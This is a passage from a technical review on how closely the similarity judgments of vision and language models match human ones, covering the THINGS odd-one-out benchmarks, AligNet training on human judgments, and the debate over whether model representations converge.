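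The strongest predictor of agreement with human judgments was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests after it has learned to predict text. Larger models and models with more training data also did better, but the number of parameters had little effect after adjusting for other properties. Training on pictures was associated with slightly lower agreement after the same adjustment. This need not contradict the better results Du and colleagues found for multimodal models, since Studdiford and colleagues asked all their questions in words and tested few multimodal models.

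Instruction tuning may have improved the models' answers more than their concepts. A model trained only to continue text may have a suitable measure of similarity but still be bad at answering questions about it. Consistent with this, agreement with people correlated (0.68) with scores on an instruction-following test. These findings are all correlations across existing models, so they do not show that changing one factor would change the agreement.

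General ability was not enough for high agreement with human judgments. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models that score much lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed embedding, did notably well. It therefore seems that a system can learn much of how people judge the similarity of common objects from simple patterns in how people use words.

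*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on several tasks, including 500 THINGS triplets. The commercial models saw three numbered pictures side by side and gave the number of the odd one out. GPT-5.5 did best, matching the most common human answer 56.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 47.6%. CLIP, a much older model, scored 49.8%, with its choices computed from its representations. Always giving the same number would have scored 39%.

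Athreya and Malladi estimate the ceiling at 86.3%, based on how consistently people answer when asked again. The lower ceiling of 67% is for matching individual answers, which is harder than matching the most common one. GPT-5.5 falls short of both by more than the margin of error, which is at most 4.4 percentage points.

Some of these scores probably reflect the test more than the models' concepts. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%, no better than always giving the same number, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 54.6%. GPT-5.4's low score is more likely due to trouble with the format or a different interpretation of the question than to an inability to pick the odd one out of three common objects. The instructions asked only which object was "least similar to the other two", without specifying in what respect.

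A model that resembles people on one task may not resemble them on another. Correlations between the models' rankings on the four tasks that Athreya and Malladi used ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Among models whose choices came from their representations, DINOv2 was best at picking the odd color, while CLIP was best with objects. In a task on naming silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Only four of those 34 matched people in which pictures they got wrong as closely as people match one another.

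### Shared dimensions with different weights

A low overall correlation can underestimate how much a model has in common with people, because the model may have the same dimensions but weight them differently. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, therefore compared the dimensions one by one. They asked models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into positions in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched this space to match one derived from human ratings.

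GPT-4o's positions for the rocks correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for coarseness of grain, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. The hue correlation rose to 0.80 when GPT-4o's space had ten dimensions instead of eight, so the model did represent hue, but the eight-dimensional space captured little of it. An ordinary image classifier's correlation for hue was 0.01. Because the fitting could stretch each dimension separately, these correlations are evidence that GPT-4o has the human dimensions, but not that it weights them as people do.

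Sanders and colleagues also used the spaces in Nosofsky's model to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten types. In this model, the probability of choosing a type depends on how similar the rock is to known examples of it. GPT-4o's space explained 89.5% of the variance in people's choices, and the space from people's own ratings explained 83.5%. The difference is probably due to noise in the human ratings, because most pairs of rocks had only one or two. When Sanders and colleagues added five more dimensions and let the weights vary, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points (92.8% against 92.1%).

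A model can therefore estimate people's average similarity judgments better than a sparse set of human ratings can. But two of the four vision-language models did worse than the human ratings in the simpler version of the test, and the image classifier explained only 55%. Rocks are also a narrow domain in which similarity depends mostly on appearance, so it is unclear whether the result extends to concepts such as dogs and trucks.

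### What a correlation can hide

Even an untrained network's distances can correlate positively with human similarity judgments. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, compared the distances in eight trained vision models with two sets of human judgments. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.70 for seven of the models, and 0.29 and 0.23 for the eighth, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. A network with random weights had a correlation of 0.11 on both sets, and a comparison of raw pixels had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20, presumably because pictures of similar things tend to have similar colors and layouts.

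All of these correlations were statistically significant, so significance does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but training made the correlations much larger. One model trained on head-camera recordings from a single child scored 0.68 on the THINGS judgments, close to the highest score of 0.70, but only 0.43 on the other set. Some human-like structure can therefore come from much less varied experience than most vision models get.

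A model's distances can correlate very highly with people's and still be systematically wrong. Suppose there are four animals and four vehicles, and every animal is at distance 9 from every vehicle, both for people and for the model. For people, each animal is at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the other three animals, and likewise for the vehicles. The model swaps the 1s and 3s. Each animal's nearest neighbor in the model is then the animal that people place farthest from it, but the correlation over all 28 pairs is still 0.95, because the gap between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variation.

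Testers can detect this by computing the correlation separately within each category. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models represent the concepts of animals and food well, which helps in separating a dog from a truck. Studdiford and colleagues looked only within categories and found that language models agreed with people less about animals and foods than about furniture and containers. The two studies tested different kinds of models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but separating categories well doesn't guarantee agreement with people within them.

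Averaging across people can also make agreement look stronger than it is for individuals. In the experiment by Simkova and colleagues, the average distances between photographs correlated at 0.781 with the average distances between their captions. When they compared one person's distances for the photographs with another person's distances for the captions, the correlation averaged only 0.161. Much of the gap is noise that averaging removes, but some may reflect the individual differences described earlier.

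Most of the tests also use ordinary photographs of common objects, where things that look alike are usually the same kind of thing. A high correlation on these tests is good evidence that a model would sort other photographs like these roughly as people do, but much weaker evidence about unusual cases such as the stuffed toy dog. None of these tests included a search for inputs that exploit the model's distances.

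Finally, a fixed distance may not capture how people use similarity. Vera reanalyzed experiments in which 520 adults learned a made-up word from a few pictures and then chose other pictures it applied to. After seeing three examples of a narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they applied the word to only 1.1% of the more distantly related pictures, such as other kinds of animals. After three varied examples, such as three different animals, they applied it to 77.5% of those distantly related pictures. But in the representation of a small version of DINOv2, the average distance from these pictures to the center of the examples fell only from 0.89 to 0.85.

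Vera also tried to imitate the adults with a simple rule that accepts every picture within a set distance of the center. With the best cutoff for any trained model, going from narrow to varied examples raised acceptance by 67 percentage points, compared with 76 for the adults. The gap is only about one picture in 12, so this test is weak evidence against the rule. The choice of examples still had a very large effect on people after Vera accounted for distance, whether to the center or to the individual examples, which is stronger evidence against the rule. People probably inferred from the variety of the examples how widely the word applied.

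## Experiments that train models on human similarity judgments

Researchers can also train a model on people's similarity judgments. This greatly increases the model's agreement with new judgments and sometimes improves its performance on other tasks. It also makes verification harder, because a model trained to give people's answers will do well on questions like those in its training whether or not it has learned the intended metric.

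### Adjusting a finished model

The simplest method keeps a finished model and changes how much each of its features counts. If fᵢ(A) is the value of feature i for picture A, the adjusted similarity of two pictures is

s(A, B) = w₁f₁(A)f₁(B) + w₂f₂(A)f₂(B) + …

and training finds the weights w that best fit people's ratings. The toy model that gave too much weight to roads had a similarity of 9 for dog and truck and 1 for dog and fish. A weight of 0.1 on its road feature lowers the 9 to 0.9 and makes the truck the odd one out.

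Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) review earlier results with this method in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*. For pictures of vehicles, the method raised the share of variance explained in new ratings from 51% to 58%. Pruning, which drops some features and leaves the rest unchanged, did better for pictures of animals, raising the share from 61% to 75% while keeping only 20% of the units in one layer of an image classifier.

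A linear map is more flexible, because it can also combine features. It replaces each representation x with Wx + b, where training finds the matrix W and the list of numbers b. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues fitted such maps to the odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 THINGS objects. A map fitted without regard to the original representation seriously damaged that representation. In a version of CLIP, only 12.2% of 50,000 test photographs kept the same nearest neighbor.

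They therefore added two penalties. The training score for the new map, which they called gLocal, was

(1 − α) × (misfit to human choices) + α × (change in each picture's neighbors) + λ × (change in W)

where the last term measures how far W is from merely rescaling the representation, and α and λ set the balance. With this map, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbor.

The two maps gave different nearest neighbors for at least 64% of the photographs, where the gLocal map kept the original nearest neighbor and the other map did not. Yet both scored about 60% on held-out human triplets, within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The scores were probably so close because THINGS has one photograph of each object, so people's answers contain no information about which two photographs of the same object are most alike.

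The difference did appear in other tasks, such as few-shot learning, where a classifier learns each category from a handful of labeled examples. With five examples per category, one CLIP model averaged 67.7% accuracy with its original representations, 47.6% with the unrestricted map and 69.9% with gLocal. The gain seems to depend on the human answers, because training gLocal on deliberately wrong answers either changed nothing or made few-shot learning much worse. However, gLocal did not consistently help models trained on ImageNet labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that a linear map works only if the model already represents the concepts that people use.

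### How AligNet works

Changing a model more deeply requires retraining the whole network, and the THINGS data are not varied enough for that. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that large models quickly overfit to the small set of images and forget many of their earlier skills. AligNet (Muttenthaler and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) avoids this by using a model that imitates people to label far more images than people could.

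The teacher model is SigLIP-So400m, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers froze it and fitted a linear map to 4.7 million THINGS answers from 12,340 people. This raised its accuracy on held-out triplets from 44.24% to 61.7%, close to the noise ceiling.

They fitted the map to probabilities instead of single choices so that the teacher would also learn how uncertain people are. THINGS usually has only one person's answer to a triplet, which isn't enough to determine the probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from people's answers to other triplets. Their statistical model gives each object an uncertain position and averages the predictions over 50 random draws of the positions.

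Three random pictures out of the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet usually have little to do with each other. To choose better questions, the researchers sorted the pictures into 500 clusters by their positions in the teacher's adjusted representation, then built 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Students trained on random triplets instead were consistently worse at learning from a single example. Choosing triplets by ImageNet's own labels worked as well as using the clusters.

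The teacher then answered every triplet, and other vision models, the students, learned to give the same answers. For each triplet, the similarities of the three pairs become probabilities:

p(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all three pairs)

Here s(i, j) is the dot product of two representations and τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, the loss for the triplet is the KL divergence

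p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/q₃)

Suppose the teacher's similarities are 2 for dog and fish, 1 for dog and truck, and 0 for fish and truck. With τ = 1, the teacher's probabilities for these pairs are 67%, 24% and 9%. A student that finds all three pairs equally similar has a loss of 0.27, and one that swaps the similarities of the first two pairs has a loss of 0.42. The loss is zero only if all three probabilities match the teacher's, so the student also learns that a dog is more like a truck than a fish is, which it could not learn from the most similar pair alone.

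All of the student's weights can change, but a further penalty keeps them close to their original values. The students included image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the self-supervised models DINOv1 and DINOv2, a smaller SigLIP model, and CapPa, which was trained to caption images.

### Agreement at three levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgments called Levels, which has three types of triplets. Coarse triplets contain pictures from three different categories, fine-grained triplets contain three pictures from the same category, and class-boundary triplets contain two from one category and one from another. Five people answered each triplet, and 473 participants remained after exclusions.

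Gains were largest on coarse triplets. The original models picked the same odd one out as most people on 35.45% to 57.38% of them, and the AligNet versions did so on 65.70% to 68.60%. The largest classifier improved the most, from 35.45% to 68.60%. In an example from Lampinen and Greff, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, but most of the original vision models pick the cat because they respond more to background color and texture.

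The supplement to Muttenthaler and colleagues' paper lets readers separate the effects of the method's steps. The table gives accuracy on coarse triplets for four student models of the same size.

| Student | Original | Trained by the teacher before its adjustment to people | Linear map only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 36.10% | 56.15% | 40.96% | 67.72% |
| CapPa | 42.99% | 53.55% | 66.73% | 66.06% |
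| SigLIP | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.17% | 68.47% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 49.37% | 66.09% | 68.56% |

About 20 of the classifier's 32 points of improvement came from imitating a better model, without human similarity judgments. The same imitation made DINOv2 worse, so its whole gain came from the human judgments. A linear map was nearly enough for the three models that had not learned from ImageNet labels, but it did little for the classifier. This fits the conjecture that a linear map can only use concepts the model already has.

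The gains on fine-grained triplets were smaller. Most students started between 41% and 58% and rose to between 59% and 62%, while DINOv1 started at 62.92% and stayed there. Even these gains are somewhat surprising, because the human answers used in training mostly concern broad categories. On class-boundary triplets, the original models scored between 70.37% and 93.67%, and the AligNet versions all scored between 93.09% and 94.24%.

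The students also became uncertain about roughly the same triplets as people. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, and people's by how long they took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two was −0.014 to 0.184 for the original models. The main text gives 0.479 to 0.506 after training, but the supplement gives close to 0.4 for coarse triplets and close to 0.5 for class-boundary ones, so the main text probably has the two types switched. Even 0.4 is respectable, because how much people disagreed about a coarse triplet correlated at only 0.325 with how long they took, although disagreement among five people is a noisy measure.

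### Scoring higher than people

Every AligNet student scored above human-to-human agreement on coarse triplets (61.92%) and class-boundary triplets (89.21%), but not on fine-grained triplets (65.92%). This does not mean that the models judge similarity better than people do, because the researchers compared each model with the majority answer but each person with the majority of the other four. A model can learn the most common answer, while a person's answer reflects individual views and lapses of attention.

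Suppose that for every triplet, 70% of people would pick the truck and 30% the fish. A model that always picks the truck would match the majority of five people 84% of the time, which is the best possible score in this example. Human agreement, measured by how often one person matches the majority of the other four, would be only 61% if a coin flip settles ties. The example doesn't estimate the limit for Levels, because people disagree more on some real triplets than on others, but a model that scores 68% could still be well below that limit.

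The score also doesn't measure whether the majority is right. A judgment predictor would have this advantage over individual people. An average of 68% is compatible with systematic errors on particular kinds of pictures, because the other 32% may include both close calls and clear mistakes.

### How far the improvement extends

The held-out THINGS triplets are the weakest test of generalization because they come from the same collection as the teacher's training data. Two older data sets are more independent because different people produced them, by arranging pictures on a screen. The standard-sized classifier's similarities correlated with these judgments at only 0.056 and 0.046 before AligNet training, and at 0.748 and 0.660 after it. The judgments in Levels are also separate from the teacher's training data, but the photographs come from ImageNet, like those in the AligNet triplets.

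*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their originals and found that average triplet accuracy rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The AligNet models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects, somewhat better than the originals.

In a data set of similarity ratings within single categories, AligNet clearly improved agreement with people about animals and automobiles, but apparently not about fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles. If so, the training improved the metric mainly for concepts similar to those in the human data, and a test on animals alone would have made the metric look better than it was.

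A network may also need to learn little more than broad categories to agree closely with the THINGS judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into very broad classes, without using any similarity judgments. These networks matched the THINGS judgments better than every other network in the comparison, including CLIP, DINO and a network trained on 1,000 classes.

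Ordinary test pictures may not show where two metrics differ, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also searched for disagreements. They compared an AligNet student with a student of the unadjusted teacher. Within each ImageNet category, they looked for the two pictures that one student scored as much more similar than the other did. They kept the 100 pairs with the strongest disagreement in each direction and asked 49 people to rate the similarity in content within the 200 pairs.

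All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs to which the AligNet student assigned higher similarity. Across the pairs, the ratings correlated at 0.641 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.122 with the other student's. The other student apparently relied more on superficial differences, such as whether a picture was in color or black and white.

This is better evidence than another random sample, because the two metrics predict different answers on every pair. But the instructions told people to ignore superficial features, which favored a metric based on content. The search also could not find errors that the two students share. They probably share some, because they started from the same network and learned from versions of the same teacher. Finding those errors would require searching for disagreements between the AligNet student and people.

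AligNet also improved performance on tasks that do not involve similarity judgments. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's representations, with one labeled example per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at distinguishing pet breeds. However, models trained to imitate the unadjusted teacher gained nearly as much, so most of this improvement came from the teacher and the imitation method. The human judgments added a small but consistent benefit.

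The researchers also used four tests of distribution shift, in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. AligNet improved every model, including the teacher's own network, on all four. The teacher could hardly gain much from imitating itself, so its improvement suggests that the human judgments mattered more here. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. On blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings, most models improved slightly, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse.

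These results support the claim that AligNet's metric is right more often on unfamiliar pictures. They do not test whether it stays accurate when something optimizes against it, as in attacks that alter pictures to fool LPIPS and DreamSim, two other learned distances.

### Adding context and categories

AligNet gives each picture a fixed position, so its similarities can't change with the context as people's do. Born and colleagues tried to add this. Their model computes the similarity of pictures x and y in the context of picture c as

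s(x, y | c) = (B x) · (B y)

where the matrix B depends on c. B reduces each representation from 768 numbers to 16 or 32, and so determines which properties count. The data came from trials like the deer example described earlier, in which people chose the two pictures out of eight that were most similar to a query picture. Each triplet contained the two chosen pictures and one other, which counted as the odd one out, with the query as the context. About a million triplets were for training and 126,000 for testing.

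| Model | As it was | With a fixed map trained on this task | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| AligNet image classifier | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| Original DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| AligNet DINOv2 | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |

The first column is further evidence that AligNet generalizes, because its training did not include these judgments. Training the AligNet models on a million more judgments improved them by only one or two points when their similarities were fixed, but by 9 to 11 points when the similarities could depend on context.

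Part of that gain may come from how the triplets were made, because the odd one out was defined as the picture that people did not choose. If B measures only how much each picture resembles the query, and the three pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, then the products for the three pairs are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.16. The first two pictures form the most similar pair, so the third is the odd one out. Picking the lowest-scoring picture in this way is always right if the scores match people's choices. The model could therefore do well without learning how context changes the three pictures' similarity to each other. The models with fixed similarities could not use this method because they never saw the query. A fairer test would ask people for the odd one out directly, with the context picture in view.

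Bavaresco and colleagues pruned a vision model separately for animals, fruits, vegetables, vehicles and furniture, and found that the features that best predicted human judgments differed between categories. This alone would be weak evidence against fixed weights, because networks store the same information in many features and pruning could pick different copies of it. The researchers therefore also compared the subspaces that the selected features define, meaning the combinations of properties the features can express, and found that these differed too. Even within a category, predicting judgments about very similar objects required different features from predicting judgments about less similar ones. Like the results with context, this favors a family of distances with adjustable weights over a single fixed metric.

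### Similarity and learning human values

Human-like similarity could be useful for alignment even if it is imperfect, because it might help a system learn other things from people with fewer examples. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths used information theory to predict that models with high or low agreement with human similarity judgments would learn better from few examples than models in between. They found this U-shaped pattern among 491 vision models.

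For example, when the question is which of two things is closer to a third, a learner that always disagrees with people has as much information about their judgments as one that always agrees, because its answers can be reversed. A learner that agrees half the time has no such information. Real models are unlikely to consistently give the opposite answer from people, and a model with low agreement may just have useful features that people ignore.

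Models with high agreement therefore often did well at few-shot learning, but so did some models with lower agreement. The high-agreement models were also more robust to difficult natural pictures and to changes in the kind of picture. But these are correlations among existing models, and raising a model's agreement does not always help. The unrestricted linear map raised one CLIP model's agreement with people but lowered its few-shot accuracy by 20 points.

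Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) applied the idea to values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their agents repeatedly chose among written descriptions of actions and saw only the reward for the one they chose, a setup called a multi-armed bandit. The rewards were people's judgments of the actions, first for morality and then for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Agents whose measures of similarity between actions were closer to people's made fewer harmful choices while learning and generalized better to new actions.

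How an agent measures similarity can affect which actions it tries. Suppose an agent knows that handing in a found phone is worth 10 and that stealing a bicycle is worth 0, and it estimates the value of keeping a found phone by averaging the two, weighted by similarity. If it compares wording, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate is then 8, and the agent may try keeping the phone to test that estimate. If it compares actions as people do, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8. The estimate is then 2, and the agent has little reason to try.

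People probably consider keeping a phone similar to stealing partly because both are wrong, so their similarity judgments about actions already contain some of the values that the agent has to learn. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such judgments help an agent learn values safely, but much weaker evidence that training on photographs of objects, as in AligNet, would do the same.

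## Comparisons between models and the claim that representations converge

Collecting human similarity judgments is slow, and a system trained on them may only learn to predict what people say. Comparing models with one another requires no human judgments. If systems that learned in very different ways end up with the same similarities, those similarities may come from the world itself, and people may have learned them too.

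### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", regardless of their training objective or whether they learn from pictures or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and models supposedly recover more and more of the world that casts them. The idea resembles Wentworth's natural abstractions, but it concerns similarities that researchers can measure in existing networks.

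Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They checked whether pictures that were close together in a vision model's representation had captions that were close together in a language model's. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representation matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also improved the match.

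Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain. Larger models can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, which leaves less room for idiosyncratic ones. This argument applies only to systems that perform many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structure may do better with shortcuts that no other system would use.

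They also worked out what the shared representation would be in an idealized world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. For the best such model,

f(a) · f(b) = ln( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If 10% of scenes contain a dog and 2% contain a leash, chance alone would put both in 0.2% of scenes. If they actually occur together in 1%, the logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and for words, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same dot products and therefore the same distances.

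Even in this ideal case, the models might not converge on the distance that designers want. The formula puts a dog close to a leash. People do the same when they judge by context, but not when they judge by appearance. But co-occurrence sometimes matches human perception. Huh and colleagues found that colors arranged by how often they occur together, in either pictures or text, have roughly the layout that people perceive.

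Huh and colleagues accept that their argument is limited because real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one. Many pictures fit the same caption, and no picture clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Ramidi and Scharp agree that different kinds of embeddings share structure, but they reject the inference from this to a Platonic reality. They argue that representations cannot converge on the statistical structure of the world because that structure is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation.

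### Two scores for agreement between models

Most of the evidence uses one of two scores. The first, mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, is the share of an item's k nearest neighbors that two models have in common, averaged over all items. For example, if a dog's three nearest neighbors are a wolf, a cat and a fox in one model, and a wolf, a cat and a leash in the other, the overlap for the dog is 2/3.

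Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs of items at once. One shifts each model's representations so that their average is zero, then takes the dot product of every pair of items. If these are aᵢⱼ in one model and bᵢⱼ in the other,

CKA = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢⱼ² × Σ bᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if the representations are the same up to rotation, shift and scale. If each model describes an item by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers.

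The following toy models place four things on a line. The overlap is for k = 1.

| Model | Dog | Cat | Fish | Truck | Neighbor overlap with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.90 |

Model B has a different nearest neighbor from model A for every item, but its CKA with model A is almost perfect because the large gap between the truck and the animals dominates the sums. Model C has the same nearest neighbors as model A, but the truck is 10 times as far from the dog as the fish is in model A and only 2.3 times as far in model C. A model can therefore get a high value on either score and still have distances that would be badly wrong for some purposes.

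Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, with k = 10. The highest overlap was 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbors in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

### What unrelated models would score

Two unrelated models still share some neighbors by chance. If one model's list contains k of the n − 1 other items, each item on the second model's list has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the first. For 10 neighbors among 1,024 items, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.16 is far above chance.

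CKA has a much higher chance level, which depends on the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that it rises with the width of the models, meaning how many numbers they use to represent each item. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average over random pairings,

√(r₁ r₂) / (n − 1)

where r₁ and r₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the items vary in each model. For 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.10 if both models have 100 effective dimensions, and 0.39 if both have 400.

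Depth also raises the scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models to compare, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. With more comparisons, the highest score is likely to be higher by chance. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge even if they have nothing in common.

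Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, then repeating the search for the best layers and recomputing the score. They did this many times and took a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is zero if the original score s is below c, and (s − c)/(1 − c) otherwise. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of large models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the small pair now ranks higher.

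The study applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's performance. Afterward, it correlated at only 0.45, and the correlations for several other scores that compare all items at once fell similarly. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85, but a version of CKA that considers only the distances between close items showed no agreement after calibration. As the language models improved, they increasingly matched the vision models in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors are.

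Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same distances must have the same neighbors, but not vice versa.

Nearest neighbors are enough for a system that only looks up the most similar past case, but an AI system that has to limit its side effects also needs a measure of how large those effects are.

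### Whether structure or scale matters

Neighbor overlap compares only each item's nearest neighbors and ignores how far away they are, while CKA compares all items and depends on distances. Either difference could explain why only one of the trends remained after calibration.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two with a score that covers all the items but ignores distances. The score measures the overlap between models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item. In models A and C above, the links are dog–cat, cat–fish and fish–truck. Model B shares only the cat–fish link. Tree overlap survived calibration as well as neighbor overlap did, and both generally rose with model size.

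They then required the models to agree on distances too. They put each model's distances on a common scale and gave every shared link the weight

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models and τ is the tolerance. The table gives the weight for a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and how much of the average calibrated agreement remained across the 204 pairs of models.

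| Tolerance τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbor overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the last row is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks. You et al. put more weight on the trend with model size, which flattened as they required closer agreement on distances. They concluded that models converge on structure, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

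The middle row suggests that shared links typically differed in length by about 10%. That error might be acceptable for many uses, but the test covers only links that both models selected. These mostly connect close items, and the test leaves out the long distances that matter for judging large changes. Also, most distances in representations with many dimensions are similar, so 10% may be large compared with the real differences between items.

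### Larger samples

A sample of 1,024 pictures may also make the models look more alike than they are. If it contains only a few cars, they will be neighbors in every model because nothing else is close. In a larger sample, a vision model might match a car with others photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by drawing each item's nearest neighbors from larger collections. With 10 neighbors, the overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 for 1,024 items and 0.008 for 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a larger collection does not necessarily bring the overlap close to zero.

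The overlap between vision and language models remained stable when the number of neighbors was always 1% of the collection. But 1% of 15 million items is 150,000 neighbors, so the models may agree on little more than grouping animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues found. Agreement with vision models leveled off when they measured language models' ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they measured it by text prediction and common sense. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but it stayed well below the agreement between two vision models, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

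They concluded that vision and language models share coarse structure but organize the details differently, though their own numbers are a little less clear-cut. Distances between pictures correlated with distances between captions 51–58% as strongly as the distances from two good vision models correlated with each other. Within single categories, where all the differences are fine ones, the figure was 77–85%. The models therefore seem to share some detail, and to differ partly in how distances within one category compare with distances in another.

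The choice of data affects how much models appear to agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on both the model and the items it is given, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement. The choice of data also matters for human-concept distances, since a designer who tests a distance on a sparse collection learns little about close comparisons.

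### A ranking of the claims

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies conflict mainly because they test claims of different strength. The main ones, from strongest to weakest, are that two models have

- the same distances
- the same distances up to a change of scale
- the same order of all distances, from shortest to longest
- the same ranking of the other items by distance from each item
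- the same k nearest neighbors for each item.

Each claim implies those below it. Models A and C satisfy the last three claims but not the first two. The Platonic hypothesis in its ideal form is the strongest claim, but Huh and colleagues mainly supported it with neighbor overlap, which tests the weakest claim.

Comparing models' minimum spanning trees adds less to a measure of neighbor overlap than You and colleagues suggested. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that they become more common as models get larger.

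They also attributed the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a larger collection. When they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting values hardly changed. The two explanations are compatible, since a larger collection tests finer distinctions, and vision and language models disagree more about those.

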